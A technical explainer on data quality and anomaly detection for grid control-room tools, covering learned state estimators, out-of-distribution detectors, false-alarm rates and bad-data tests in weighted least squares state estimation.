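A learned tool that withholds its output when U exceeds a threshold fails visibly, much like an analysis that does not converge. A natural threshold is the distance between the result and the line's limit. The false result of 466 MW is 34 MW below the limit and has a U of 54 MW, so the tool would withhold it. The result near 520 MW is about 20 MW above the limit and has a U of only 4 MW, so the tool would show it. However, a communications failure can cause many inputs to be flagged at once, leaving operators without the tool during a disturbance.

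Staff therefore need a fallback and a rule for when to use it. *Real-time Assessments* (Calhoun and Thiry, 2021) summarises a joint review by FERC, NERC and the regional entities, which visited nine control rooms. Calhoun and Thiry advise organisations to define when to start an alternative assessment, for example after 10 or 15 minutes, which fits within the 30-minute requirement. They also recommend metrics that let System Operators measure the impact of data accuracy. A sensitivity-weighted score comes closer to measuring that impact than a count does, but a count is still a useful second check in case the model's sensitivities are wrong.

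### Experiments with missing and corrupted inputs

Moshtagh and colleagues tested their estimator on the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test grid, with PMUs at only the 11 highest-voltage buses. The estimator is a graph neural network, which updates the values at each bus using those of its neighbours. When they corrupted between 10% and 50% of the PMU inputs with outliers, the estimation errors rose considerably. The errors stayed low when they applied a Wald test to each input before estimation and replaced the readings that failed.

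The test rejects a reading z if

|z − μ₀| / σ > Q⁻¹(α/2)

where μ₀ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of good data, learned during training, Q⁻¹ converts a tail probability of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations, and α is the share of good readings that the test will reject by mistake. The replacement value is the training mean.

Applied to line A with α = 0.05, the test would accept anything within 1.96 standard deviations of 380 MW, or from about 302 to 458 MW. It would pass the frozen reading of 340 MW but reject a genuine reading of 470 MW during an emergency, which the pipeline would replace with 380 MW, hiding the stress on the line. The experiment is good evidence that a simple filter can remove gross outliers, but it provides little evidence about plausible stale values. Moshtagh and colleagues also leave the combination of bad data and a changed grid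 layout to future work.

Missing data caused less trouble. When a PMU fails, the inputs to a conventional neural network no longer match, and engineers may have to retrain it from scratch. The graph network represents a missing reading by a probability distribution based on past data. Moshtagh and colleagues averaged the errors over different combinations of failed PMUs, including all 55 ways of losing two of the 11. Errors rose with the first failure and then nearly levelled off. But an average can hide a few combinations that cause much larger errors, and a sensitivity-weighted score would need to identify those. The model's first layer uses the spread of the distributions for missing readings, but the final output is a single voltage and angle for each bus, with no indication of how much it depends on substituted readings.

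In *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) embed a conventional optimisation problem in a neural network, which learns the weight of each measurement during training. They report better estimates than several learned and conventional methods on eight test systems, in tests that included severe noise and incomplete measurements. If the weights stay fixed after training, as learned parameters normally do, they can reflect which meters are usually unreliable but not which meter froze this morning. ERCOT's confidence factors can respond to a new flag, so combining them with learned weights might work better than using either alone.

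### Errors in the training data

Suppose line A's meter was frozen for three weeks of the year used to train a model, affecting about 6% of the records. The model could learn a false relationship between that meter and the rest of the grid, and later give wrong answers even when every live reading was valid. Input flags would not reveal the problem, and the Wald test might not either, because its baseline for good data comes from the same records.

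R1 and R2 do not cover this error because they concern only the real-time data that organisations identify under TOP-003. The definition of a Real-time Assessment quoted by Calhoun and Thiry likewise refers to an evaluation "using Real-time data". NERC's example criteria, such as a reading not updated in time, make sense only for live data, and switching to another source does not repair a model that has already learned from bad records. Both points weigh against an argument that an auditor could make, that training data are necessary for the assessment because a learned tool cannot run without them.

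R1 applied to the archived readings when they first arrived as real-time data, but it required action only if they affected the assessment at the time. A stale reading that staff rightly treated as harmless in March could therefore enter a training set in September. Engineers can filter it out if the archive kept the flag. PJM noted that local databases may store original or modified data, depending on their purpose, so engineers also need to know which kind they have.

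Moshtagh and colleagues use SCADA records to learn the distribution of each load, then draw samples from those distributions and run a power-flow program to compute the matching voltages. They train on these simulated cases instead of directly on the records. This keeps isolated meter errors from creating physically impossible training cases, but an error in the network model would affect every case. If each load is sampled independently, the training data would also very rarely include cases where all loads are high together, as they are in a heatwave.

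R3 and the matching requirement in IRO-018-1(i) partly fill the gap, since a good criterion for results could detect an error whatever its cause. Neither requirement covers Balancing Authorities, so a Balancing Authority could train its demand forecast on corrupted records and still comply with R2 as long as it handled its live data properly.

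## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data a learned tool was trained on, and it can consist entirely of valid, unflagged readings. A detector scores the whole set of readings and raises a warning when the score crosses a threshold. Under TOP-010, this warning fits R3 (analysis quality) better than R1 (data quality).

### Valid readings in an unfamiliar combination

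The simplest test compares each input with its past values. *Causal Feature Selection for Weather-Driven Residential Load Forecasting* (2025), for example, defines unusual weather using the 5th and 95th percentiles of hourly temperature and precipitation in each city's training data.

Suppose a forecasting model covers a region where air conditioning drives demand, so load and temperature have a correlation of 0.95 in the training data. One afternoon, load is 2 standard deviations above its mean and temperature is 2 below. A range check with limits at 3 standard deviations passes both readings, but the training data contain almost no examples of high demand on a cool day. The thermometer may have failed, or a large data centre may have connected to the grid.

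The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of inputs, μ their means in the training data and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. For two inputs a and b, measured in standard deviations from their means and with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

With a = 2, b = −2 and ρ = 0.95, this gives (4 + 7.6 + 4) / (1 − 0.9025) = 15.6 / 0.0975 = 160. If both readings were at +2, as on an ordinary hot day, d² would be 0.4 / 0.0975 ≈ 4.1. The results differ because the gap between load and temperature normally has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32, and in the first case the gap is 4, which is more than 12 standard deviations.

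If the training data follow a normal distribution, 1% of pairs drawn from it have a d² above −2 ln 0.01 ≈ 9.2. A threshold of 9.2 would accept the hot day and reject the cool one by a wide margin.

Checking inputs one by one can also raise too many alarms. *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applied a limit of three standard deviations to each of 255 measurements on the IEEE 118-bus test grid, and counted a sample as anomalous if any measurement crossed it. This rule wrongly flagged 22% of normal samples. The rate would have been about 50% (1 − 0.9973²⁵⁵) if the measurements were independent and normally distributed, but measurements on a grid tend to move together. Despite these false alarms, the rule would still accept the cool afternoon with high demand.

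### Distance in input or feature space

The Mahalanobis distance works best when the training data form a single cluster around the mean. Grid data often form several clusters, such as summer afternoons and winter evenings, and an input in the empty space between them can lie close to the overall mean. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this problem by scoring a new input on its distance to the k closest stored training cases.

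Engineers can measure either kind of distance between raw inputs or between features, the intermediate values that a neural network computes on the way to its output. Features give more weight to what matters for the network's task, but the network may have learned to discard the difference that makes an input unfamiliar. Zhang (2026) warns in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* that when each input has very many variables, most points tend to lie at similar distances from one another, which weakens any detector based on distance.

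To choose the threshold, engineers score normal cases that they did not use to build the detector and pick the value that only a small share of them exceed. With 10,000 cases and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 100 of them exceed. This method requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but it does not measure how many of them the detector will catch. It also controls the false-alarm rate only while normal conditions stay the same.

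Consecutive five-minute readings resemble one another, so the held-out data should consist of whole days or events. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) applied this principle to a much faster task, deciding whether to trip a line. It kept each simulated episode whole when splitting the data and set a false-trip limit of 0.1% before the final test. One model then had a false-trip rate of 0.079% overall but 0.138% in the period after a fault had cleared. A control-room detector could likewise stay within its false-warning limit on average but exceed it during disturbances, when operators have the least time to deal with false warnings.

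### Density models and their failures

A density model estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution. Simple versions place a small bell-shaped curve on every training case (kernel density estimation) or fit a few larger ones to the whole set (a Gaussian mixture). Deep generative models use neural networks instead. The score is the log-likelihood, log p(x), and the detector accepts an input if

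log p(x) > ε

where engineers choose ε from held-out normal data, as they would for a distance.

Deep generative models can fail this test by assigning higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to inputs like their training data. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) trained one model on pictures of clothing and another on photographs of everyday objects. The clothing model assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing, and the object model assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to objects. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists the same failure for three major types of deep generative model.

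Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, attribute it to the difference between where density is highest and where samples fall. The Mahalanobis distance, d, shows how the two can differ. For 200 normally distributed input variables, d² averages 200 with a standard deviation of 20, whatever the correlations. Density is highest at the point where every variable equals its mean. There d² is 0, which is 10 standard deviations below the average, so a genuine sample would almost never fall near that point.

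The distinction matters for a pipeline that replaces missing readings with their training means. If all telemetry failed, the model would receive a list of zeros, and a detector that warned only about low likelihood or large distance would rate this as the most familiar input possible. Nalisnick and colleagues test whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, so they also flag likelihoods that are too high. Their test caught the unfamiliar images in several cases where a plain likelihood threshold had failed. In the example with 200 inputs, a two-sided test with a 1% false-alarm rate would accept a d² between roughly 150 and 250.

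Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, instead attribute this failure to the common assumption that the model's hidden variables follow a single bell curve. Using a mixture of several curves lowered the likelihood of unfamiliar images on two pairs of datasets. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is most common when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, start from the same explanation as Nalisnick and colleagues, but argue that a failed likelihood test does not necessarily mean the model has learned the wrong probabilities.

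These experiments all used images, so they do not show how often the problem would arise with telemetry. But frozen meters produce unusually simple data, which is a good reason to include them when testing a density model for a control room.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Engineers train it only on normal data, so it learns the relationships that usually hold among the input values. It uses these relationships to reconstruct each input, so the reconstruction is less accurate when an input breaks them. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction.

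For the load and temperature example, a very simple compressor is enough. It keeps the average of the two values and uses it to rebuild both. Readings of +2 and +2 are rebuilt exactly. Readings of +2 and −2 average to 0, so both are rebuilt as 0 and the squared error is 4 + 4 = 8, compared with 0.05 for an average training case. But readings of +10 and +10 would also be rebuilt exactly, even though they are far outside the training data. A range check would catch them, so it is worth keeping one alongside the autoencoder.

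*Generative Modeling and Decision Fusion for Unknown Event Detection and Classification* (Hu and Cheng, 2025) applies the method to PMU data. The network takes five-second windows of voltage, current and frequency data from one PMU and returns two scores for each window. One is the reconstruction error, and the other comes from a second network trained to tell real signals from rebuilt ones. Applying a threshold to a weighted sum of the scores classified 97.3% of windows correctly. Drawing a boundary around the normal cases in the plane of the two scores raised this to 99.3%.

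Hu and Cheng found the best threshold for the weighted sum by comparing the accuracy of a range of values, which requires labelled events. The boundary needs only normal data, so it would be easier to set up in a control room that has few recorded disturbances. The accuracy figures combine missed events with false alarms, which makes them hard to apply to live operation. For example, if 99.9% of windows are normal, a detector that never raises a warning is 99.9% accurate.

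A separate test left one type of event out of the training data. An ordinary classifier recognised only 10.6% of those events as new and assigned most of the others to types it had been trained on. Adding the detector, and combining results over a longer window and several PMUs, raised the figure to 66.7%. The full system labelled every non-event correctly, but about one in six of the samples it labelled as non-events were events.

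The preprocessing also limits what this detector can find. Hu and Cheng subtract each signal's average over the window, so the values centre on zero whatever the original voltage or current. This suits a search for sudden disturbances, but a grid running steadily at an unfamiliar load would look much like one running at a normal load.

### Disagreement with a reference set

Another approach compares a batch of recent inputs, such as the past hour's 12 five-minute inputs, with a reference set from the training data. One common score, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the average similarity between the batch and the reference set with the average similarity within each. Engineers score many batches of normal held-out data and set the threshold at the value that, for example, 5% of the scores exceed.

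*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested five batch scores against a target false-alarm rate of 5%, using data from outside the power sector. In one set of tests on held-out familiar data, with batches of up to 50, the rates were all between 3.3% and 6.7%, except that the maximum mean discrepancy raised no false alarms with a batch of one. This suggests that the maximum mean discrepancy hardly reacts to a single input. Batches suit gradual changes in demand better than a sudden outage, whose first unfamiliar reading would be one of 12 in its batch.

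Engineers can also score an input by how much several models disagree about it. They train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, run all of them on each new input and use the spread of their outputs as the score. For a familiar input, five models might put the flow on line A after the loss of line B at 518, 519, 520, 521 and 522 MW, a standard deviation of about 1.6 MW. For an unfamiliar input, they might return 470, 490, 505, 535 and 560 MW, a standard deviation of about 36 MW. The models diverge more on the unfamiliar input because the training data constrains their outputs less there.

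Because this score is in megawatts, an operator can compare it with how far a line is from its limit. However, the models share their training data, so an error in those data, such as a long run of readings from a frozen meter, could lead all five to give the same wrong answer. Zhang also found that the raw scores of independently trained ensembles were not comparable and had to set a separate threshold for each. A control room would therefore have to recalibrate its warning every time it retrained its models.

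### What theory allows

A detector usually has no unfamiliar examples to learn from, which limits what any method can guarantee. Fang and colleagues set out a formal theory of the problem in 2022, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) develops it further. In this theory, the training data come from a distribution D_in, while live inputs come from a mixture

(1 − π) D_in + π D_out

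where D_out is the distribution of unfamiliar inputs and π is their share. Detection is learnable if, given enough training data, the detector's error can come as close as desired to the lowest possible error, for every pair of distributions under consideration. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* concludes that no single algorithm may achieve this in all situations, but identifies conditions under which it is possible.

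Perfect detection is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be identical. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that placing the two in separate regions is not enough to make it possible. Any finite set of training cases is consistent with infinitely many boundaries, so the data do not determine whether a gap between two cases belongs to the familiar region or the unfamiliar one.

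A guarantee is possible if the regions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are at least a known distance τ apart. A nearest-neighbour detector can then accept every input within τ of a training case and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as training data accumulate. If the size of the familiar region also has a known limit, engineers can calculate in advance how much data is enough. Without that limit, the amount depends on a distribution they do not know. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results when the regions are separate and one of the distributions has a sufficiently smooth density, even without a gap of known size.

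How well a grid meets these conditions depends on what changes. Opening a major line can alter many flows at once and may leave a clear gap between old and new readings. Gradual growth in demand leaves no such gap, so the guarantee based on τ would not cover it.

The limited amount of data is another obstacle. Twenty inputs with ten levels each have 10²⁰ combinations, while a year of five-minute records contains 105,120 cases. Physical laws and daily routines rule out most of those combinations, which is probably why detectors work far better in practice than one would expect from this count.

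### Tests on power-system data

Zhang compared several families of detector on the same task. The machine-learning tool was a controller for a simulated distribution network, the lower-voltage part of the grid that delivers power to customers. The unfamiliar cases included noisy sensors, simulated cyberattacks, load surges, losses of solar output, and real load and weather records absent from the controller's training data.

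| Detector | AUROC | False alarms when 95% of unfamiliar cases are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among 11 models | 0.986 | 5.8% |
| Disagreement among 5 models | 0.979 | 7.8% |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.977 | 5.9% |
| Nearest neighbours (k = 5) | 0.976 | 6.0% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | 6.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.4% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The differences between most methods are small compared with the variation between runs. The two simple density models worked well here and showed no sign of the failure seen in deep models of images.

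AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all possible thresholds, but a detector in use has a single threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors attached to learned controllers, therefore also reports the false-alarm rate when the threshold is set to detect 95% of anomalies. For one of its nine types of anomaly, the detector with the fewest false alarms did not have the best AUROC. The false-alarm rate is still optimistic for a control room, because calculating it requires setting the threshold using unfamiliar cases, and engineers setting a real threshold would not have data from the next storm.

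Cerar, Sodin and colleagues (2026), in *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening*, tested a much stricter rule on seven months of data from ELES, Slovenia's transmission system operator. Their tool estimates how long a short circuit can last before generators lose synchronism. It looks up similar past grid states that engineers have already simulated, and gives an estimate only if one of them has exactly the same lines in service as the state being assessed.

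The tool could return an answer for 73.5% of the ELES cases when it could use both earlier and later states, but for 56.3% when it could use only states recorded before each query, as in live operation. The 4,393 grid states included 1,785 different line configurations, more than half of which occurred only once. Most of the others appeared for a few hours and rarely came back. In a separate check, Cerar and colleagues froze the archive at nine different dates and found that at most 2.84% of later states had a match in the frozen archive.

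As the frozen archive shows, a detector that compares new inputs with a fixed training set can find almost everything unfamiliar within weeks if its definition of "familiar" is strict. The archive's definition was probably too strict, since all the line changes that split it were in neighbouring systems. Removing the rule lowered the average error in three samples of the data, although the largest error rose by between 4.5% and 22%.

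### An unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong output

Every detector described so far examines a model's inputs or behaviour without checking whether its results are correct. A model can extrapolate correctly to an unfamiliar input and can also be wrong about a familiar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) identifies regions inside a model's trained domain where the model fails because it learned too little or learned the wrong thing.

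A change in grid layout can also make a model's outputs wrong when its inputs look familiar. Suppose a model predicts line flows from the power supplied and used at each bus, but has no input for line status. If line B is out for maintenance on a day with typical supply and demand, every input is normal, but the power that B used to carry now flows through other lines. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) calls this an operator shift, because the relationship between inputs and outputs has changed. A detector that examined only those inputs could not find the error, however well engineers tuned it. Layout changes can also affect learned state estimators. *State Estimation as In-context Tabular Prediction* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) cites one whose voltage errors grew 19-fold and 35-fold on feeder layouts it was not trained on.

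In unfamiliar weather, some models' stated uncertainty is much more reliable than others'. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) reports that during the Texas winter storm of February 2021, a Bayesian forecaster's 90% prediction intervals contained actual demand 88.9% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a more conventional network.

Zhang ranked unfamiliar cases by score and by how much the controller's performance had dropped, to measure how closely the two matched. The rank correlation was 0.61 for disagreement among models and between −0.16 and −0.22 for the distance and density scores, so the cases that distance and density rated most unusual tended to have slightly smaller drops in performance. Those scores had separated familiar from unfamiliar cases almost as well as disagreement among models had. It would be reasonable to use them to tell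 an operator that conditions are new, but they are a poor guide to how far to trust the result.

Cerar and colleagues also found that a score's usefulness depends on the grid. On the ELES data, withholding the estimates whose nearest past case was farthest away reduced the average error more than withholding estimates based on any other score they tried. On a simulated 39-bus grid, the same rule did worse than withholding estimates at random. Disagreement among the outcomes of the retrieved cases was informative on both grids, which agrees with Zhang's result for disagreement among models. Each control room would still need to test a score against its own tool's past errors before presenting it as a measure of accuracy.

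### How many warnings would be real

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a tool that runs every five minutes produces 288 scores a day, and 1% of those is about three false warnings. Suppose that 1 interval in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar and that the detector catches 90% of them:

| | Per day |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar intervals | 288 × 0.001 = 0.288 |
| Real warnings | 0.288 × 0.9 ≈ 0.26 |
| False warnings | 287.7 × 0.01 ≈ 2.88 |
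| Share of warnings that are real | 0.26 / (0.26 + 2.88) ≈ 8% |

About 11 in 12 warnings would be false, and operators might well stop responding to them. Even if the detector caught every unfamiliar interval, only about 9% of its warnings would be real. For half of the warnings to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one false warning every four days. The best detector in Zhang's comparison had a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. Each score covered a whole simulated day, but the same rate at five-minute intervals would mean about 17 false warnings a day.

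The calculation treats each interval separately, but unfamiliar conditions usually last for some time. One interval in 1,000 adds up to nearly nine hours a year, which could be a single storm. Engineers can therefore reduce false warnings by requiring several high scores in a row. If scores were independent, requiring three would cut false warnings from 1 in 100 intervals to 1 in a million. The actual improvement would be much smaller, because an odd but harmless pattern can also last for an hour and produce several high scores in a row.

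The cumulative sum, or CuSum, is a more flexible way to accumulate evidence:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)

Here ℓₜ is positive when the latest reading fits changed conditions better than normal ones, and negative otherwise. A persistent change keeps raising S, while the effect of a single odd reading fades as normal readings follow. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. *Outage Identification from Electricity Market Data* (2026) used CuSum to detect equipment outages from simulated demand and prices. One threshold gave a false alarm about every 3,000 samples, or 250 hours at five-minute intervals. The median detection delay ranged from 1.3 to 7.7 hours across the thresholds tested, and was longer at thresholds that gave fewer false alarms. Even the shortest median delay is more than twice the 30 minutes allowed between Real-time Assessments.

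Zhang set a threshold by limiting missed cases instead of false alarms. When a score crossed it, a slower conventional optimiser took over from the learned controller. With a target of missing no more than 10% of seriously harmful cases, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94% of the extra cost from violating the network's limits in the harmful cases. With a 20% target, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88% of that cost. These tests contained many unfamiliar cases, so the optimiser should take over less often in normal operation. Still, a control room that adopted a strict limit on misses would need a conventional tool that could take over much of the time.

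Detectors have more time to gather evidence when demand changes slowly. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026) ran a detector on PJM's demand data for 2020. It raised an alarm on 5 April and dated the start of the pandemic drop to 9 March, 27 days earlier. It estimated the drop at 3.89 gigawatts (GW). A second alarm on 22 June dated the recovery to 2 June. On nine years of data from New England, 8 of its 11 alarms matched documented events such as ice storms and blizzards. The alarms hardly improved the forecasts, which already used the previous 14 days of data to adjust to the new level, but they showed when demand had shifted and by how much.

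## How a conventional state estimator reveals a bad solution

A conventional state estimator can use the network's equations to check whether live readings fit any possible state of the grid. It therefore doesn't need past readings, which out-of-distribution detectors use for comparison. Several numbers from the estimator's calculation can serve as quality indicators, although some wrong solutions pass every check.

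### Weighted least squares

In its linear form, the problem is

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of m readings, x the n unknown voltage magnitudes and angles (the state), and e the measurement errors. The matrix H has one row per meter, which gives the relationship between that meter's reading and the state. Engineers derive it from the network map and the electrical properties of the lines.

Weighted least squares chooses the state that minimises

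J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − Hᵢx)² / σᵢ²

where Hᵢ is row i of H and σᵢ is the standard deviation of meter i's normal error. The term in brackets is the residual, the difference between a reading and the value the state implies for it. Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more influence. Setting the derivative of J to zero gives

HᵀR⁻¹(z − Hx̂) = 0, so x̂ = G⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z, with G = HᵀR⁻¹H

Here x̂ is the estimate, R is a diagonal matrix of the variances σᵢ², and G is known as the gain matrix.

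On a real grid, power flows are a nonlinear function of voltages and angles, so the estimator recalculates H and solves this linear problem again at each iteration.

### Observability and convergence

The formula for x̂ works only if G has an inverse, which requires H to have rank n. When it does, engineers call the network observable, meaning that the readings determine every unknown. Having more readings than unknowns does not guarantee this, since three meters on one line provide no information about a separate line.

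Jolotia and Pareek compared their learned estimator with a conventional weighted least squares estimator on the 118-bus test grid. The grid has 235 unknowns: 118 voltage magnitudes and 117 angles relative to a reference bus. After they removed half the meters, 362 readings remained, more than the number of unknowns, but the conventional estimator returned no estimate.

Losing observability does not always stop the program, because rounding errors can make G appear to have an inverse. In some of Jolotia and Pareek's tests, the conventional estimator returned a state that was much less accurate than a simple historical average. On a 33-bus feeder, removing the meters at a single bus was enough to make the angle estimates this inaccurate, even with bad-data checks running. The condition number of G, which measures how close G is to having no inverse, stayed below 10¹³ when H had full rank and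 exceeded 10³² when H did not, so a control room could use it as a quality indicator.

Failure to converge is easier to notice, partly because it often stops contingency analysis as well. NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015) describes an estimator that failed to solve for 37 minutes, leaving the control room without contingency analysis. In another case from NERC's lessons learned, invalid numbers of the kind produced by dividing by zero spread through the calculation and stopped both the estimator and contingency analysis. Control rooms still need an alarm for this kind of failure, and NERC found that several organisations could have dealt with such outages sooner with better alarms.

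Non-convergence does not prove that the readings are bad. In Jolotia and Pareek's tests on a 70-bus network, the conventional estimator converged on only 501 of 1,080 snapshots, although H had full rank. They attribute the failures to numerical problems.

### Three meters on one flow

When the estimator converges, the residuals show how well the readings agree. Even meters that work properly can disagree if they report at slightly different times, which *Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* (2013) lists as one cause of bad data.

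Suppose three meters, each with a standard deviation of 1 MW, measure the same flow and read 100, 101 and 109 MW. The flow is the only unknown, so H is a column of three ones, G = 3 and the estimate is the average:

x̂ = (100 + 101 + 109) / 3 = 103.3 MW

The weighted sum of squared residuals is

J = (−3.33)² + (−2.33)² + 5.67² = 48.7

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, the number of surplus readings. With 3 − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom, good data give a J above 5.99 only 5% of the time. A value of 48.7 is strong evidence that at least one reading is bad.

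To find out which one, the program divides each residual by its own standard deviation:

rᵢᴺ = rᵢ / √Ωᵢᵢ, with Ω = R − HG⁻¹Hᵀ

In this example, every Ωᵢᵢ is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. This is smaller than the meter's variance of 1 because each reading pulls the estimate towards itself.

| Meter | Reading | Residual | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | −3.3 MW | −4.1 |
| 2 | 101 MW | −2.3 MW | −2.9 |
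| 3 | 109 MW | 5.7 MW | 6.9 |

*Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) uses a threshold of 3 for normalised residuals. Meter 1's residual also exceeds it, because the bad reading has pulled the estimate away from the good readings. The program therefore removes only the reading with the largest residual, ignoring the sign, and solves again. Without meter 3, the estimate is 100.5 MW and J is 0.5, well below the limit of 3.84 for one degree of freedom.

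The program can correct the reading instead of removing it, as *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) explains. Meter 3's residual shows only two-thirds of its error, so the estimated error is 5.67 ÷ (2/3) = 8.5 MW. Subtracting this from the 109 MW reading gives 100.5 MW, and the new estimate is the same as when the reading was removed.

Both tests depend on the standard deviations that engineers enter. If they entered 5 MW instead of 1 MW for each meter, J would be 48.7 / 25 = 1.9 and the largest normalised residual would be 1.4, so the estimate of 103.3 MW would pass both tests.

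The chi-square test also becomes less sensitive to a single bad reading as the network grows. When data are bad, J follows a non-central chi-square distribution, shifted upwards by an amount that depends on the errors, according to *Differentially Private Communication of Measurement Anomalies in the Smart Grid* (2024). On a grid with 1,000 surplus readings, J averages 1,000 when all the data are good, and the 95% limit is about 1,075. Adding the 48 or so that meter 3 contributed would usually leave J under that limit.

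Oracle's *Bad Data Detection* is a manual for software used on distribution grids. By default, the software checks individual meters only if the chi-square test fails, so it could skip the check that would have found meter 3. A setting makes it calculate the normalised residuals every time, which seems safer on a large network.

### Errors that leave no residual

Suppose the three meters share an instrument transformer, and a fault in it lowers every reading by 40 MW, to 60, 61 and 69 MW. The estimate also falls by 40 MW, so the residuals stay the same. The program again removes meter 3 and reports a flow of 60.5 MW with a J of 0.5, without detecting the transformer fault.

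With only one meter on the flow, and no other readings that determine it, the estimate always equals the reading and the residual is always zero. Engineers call such a reading a critical measurement because the network would not be observable without it. *Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks* (2012) explains that residuals cannot show whether such a meter is faulty. With two meters, reading 100 and 109 MW, J would be 40.5, but both normalised residuals would have the same size, 6.4, so the tests would detect an error but could not show which meter was wrong. Losing a telemetry point can therefore weaken the checks on the remaining meters, even if the network stays observable.

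The tests can also flag the wrong meter. If the true flow is 100 MW and two of the three meters read 109, the estimate is 106 MW and the correct meter has the largest normalised residual, at 7.3. The program removes it, leaving two readings that agree exactly on the wrong value. Jolotia and Pareek tested a harder case by adding errors of eight standard deviations to every measurement at six buses and on the lines connected to them. Even with both residual tests running, the conventional estimator's angle errors were 2.5 to 12.7 times as large as before.

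Some meters pull the estimate so close to their own readings that their errors barely show. Statisticians call such a measurement a leverage point. One cause, according to *Measurement placement in electric power transmission and distribution grids* (2021), is a flow meter on a line whose impedance is very different from that of other lines. For example, three lines might join the same two buses, the first with a tenth of the impedance of each of the others. The first line then carries ten times as much power as each of the others, so if the unknown x is the flow on one of those other lines, H = (10, 1, 1)ᵀ. The true flows are 400, 40 and 40 MW, and every meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 MW.

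| | Low-impedance line's meter 10 MW too high | Another line's meter 10 MW too high |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 410, 40, 40 MW | 400, 50, 40 MW |
| Estimated flows | 409.8, 41.0, 41.0 MW | 401.0, 40.1, 40.1 MW |
| J (limit 5.99) | 2.0 | 99.0 |
| Largest normalised residual (threshold 3) | 1.4 | 10.0 |

An error ten times the meter's standard deviation passes both tests on the low-impedance line but fails both by a wide margin on another line. *SOCP Convex Relaxation-Based Simultaneous State Estimation and Bad Data Identification* (2018) tested a similar arrangement on a three-bus network, with a reactance of 0.1 on one line and about 1 on the others. The normalised-residual test missed a bad flow reading on the low-reactance line and, in a separate run, a bad reading of the power injected at one end of it. A method that searched for the state and the bad data together found both bad readings.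 A test on three buses does not show how common such failures are on real grids.

A single result explains these hidden errors. Substituting z = Hx + e into the formula for the residuals gives

r = z − Hx̂ = Se, with S = I − HG⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹

Multiplying S by H gives SH = H − HG⁻¹G = 0. An error of the form Hc in the readings, where c is any change in the state, therefore adds SHc = 0 to the residuals. The estimate moves by exactly c, and neither test detects the error. Such an error turns the readings for one possible state of the grid into the readings for another, and the equations fit both equally well.

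The faulty instrument transformer produces an error of the form Hc, with H = (1, 1, 1)ᵀ and c = −40 MW. With only one meter, every possible error has this form. The error on the low-impedance line, (10, 0, 0), is close to this form because Hc is (10, 1, 1) when c = 1.

*High Impedance Fault Detection Through Quasi-Static State Estimation* (2022) splits any measurement error into a detectable part, which appears in the residuals, and a hidden part of the form Hc. It uses an "innovation index" to measure how visible an error in each meter would be. The index is √((1 − Kᵢᵢ) / Kᵢᵢ), where Kᵢᵢ is the share of meter i's error that carries over into its own estimated value. When the index is low, a small residual is weak evidence that the reading is accurate. The index is 0.14 for the low-impedance line and about 10 for each of the others.

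### When the network map is wrong

These calculations assume that H describes the actual grid. If a breaker position is wrong, the estimator uses H when the true matrix is H*, and the residuals become

r = S(H* − H)x + Se

The mapping error therefore acts like a set of measurement errors. It usually produces large residuals, but the tests may attribute them to a good meter.

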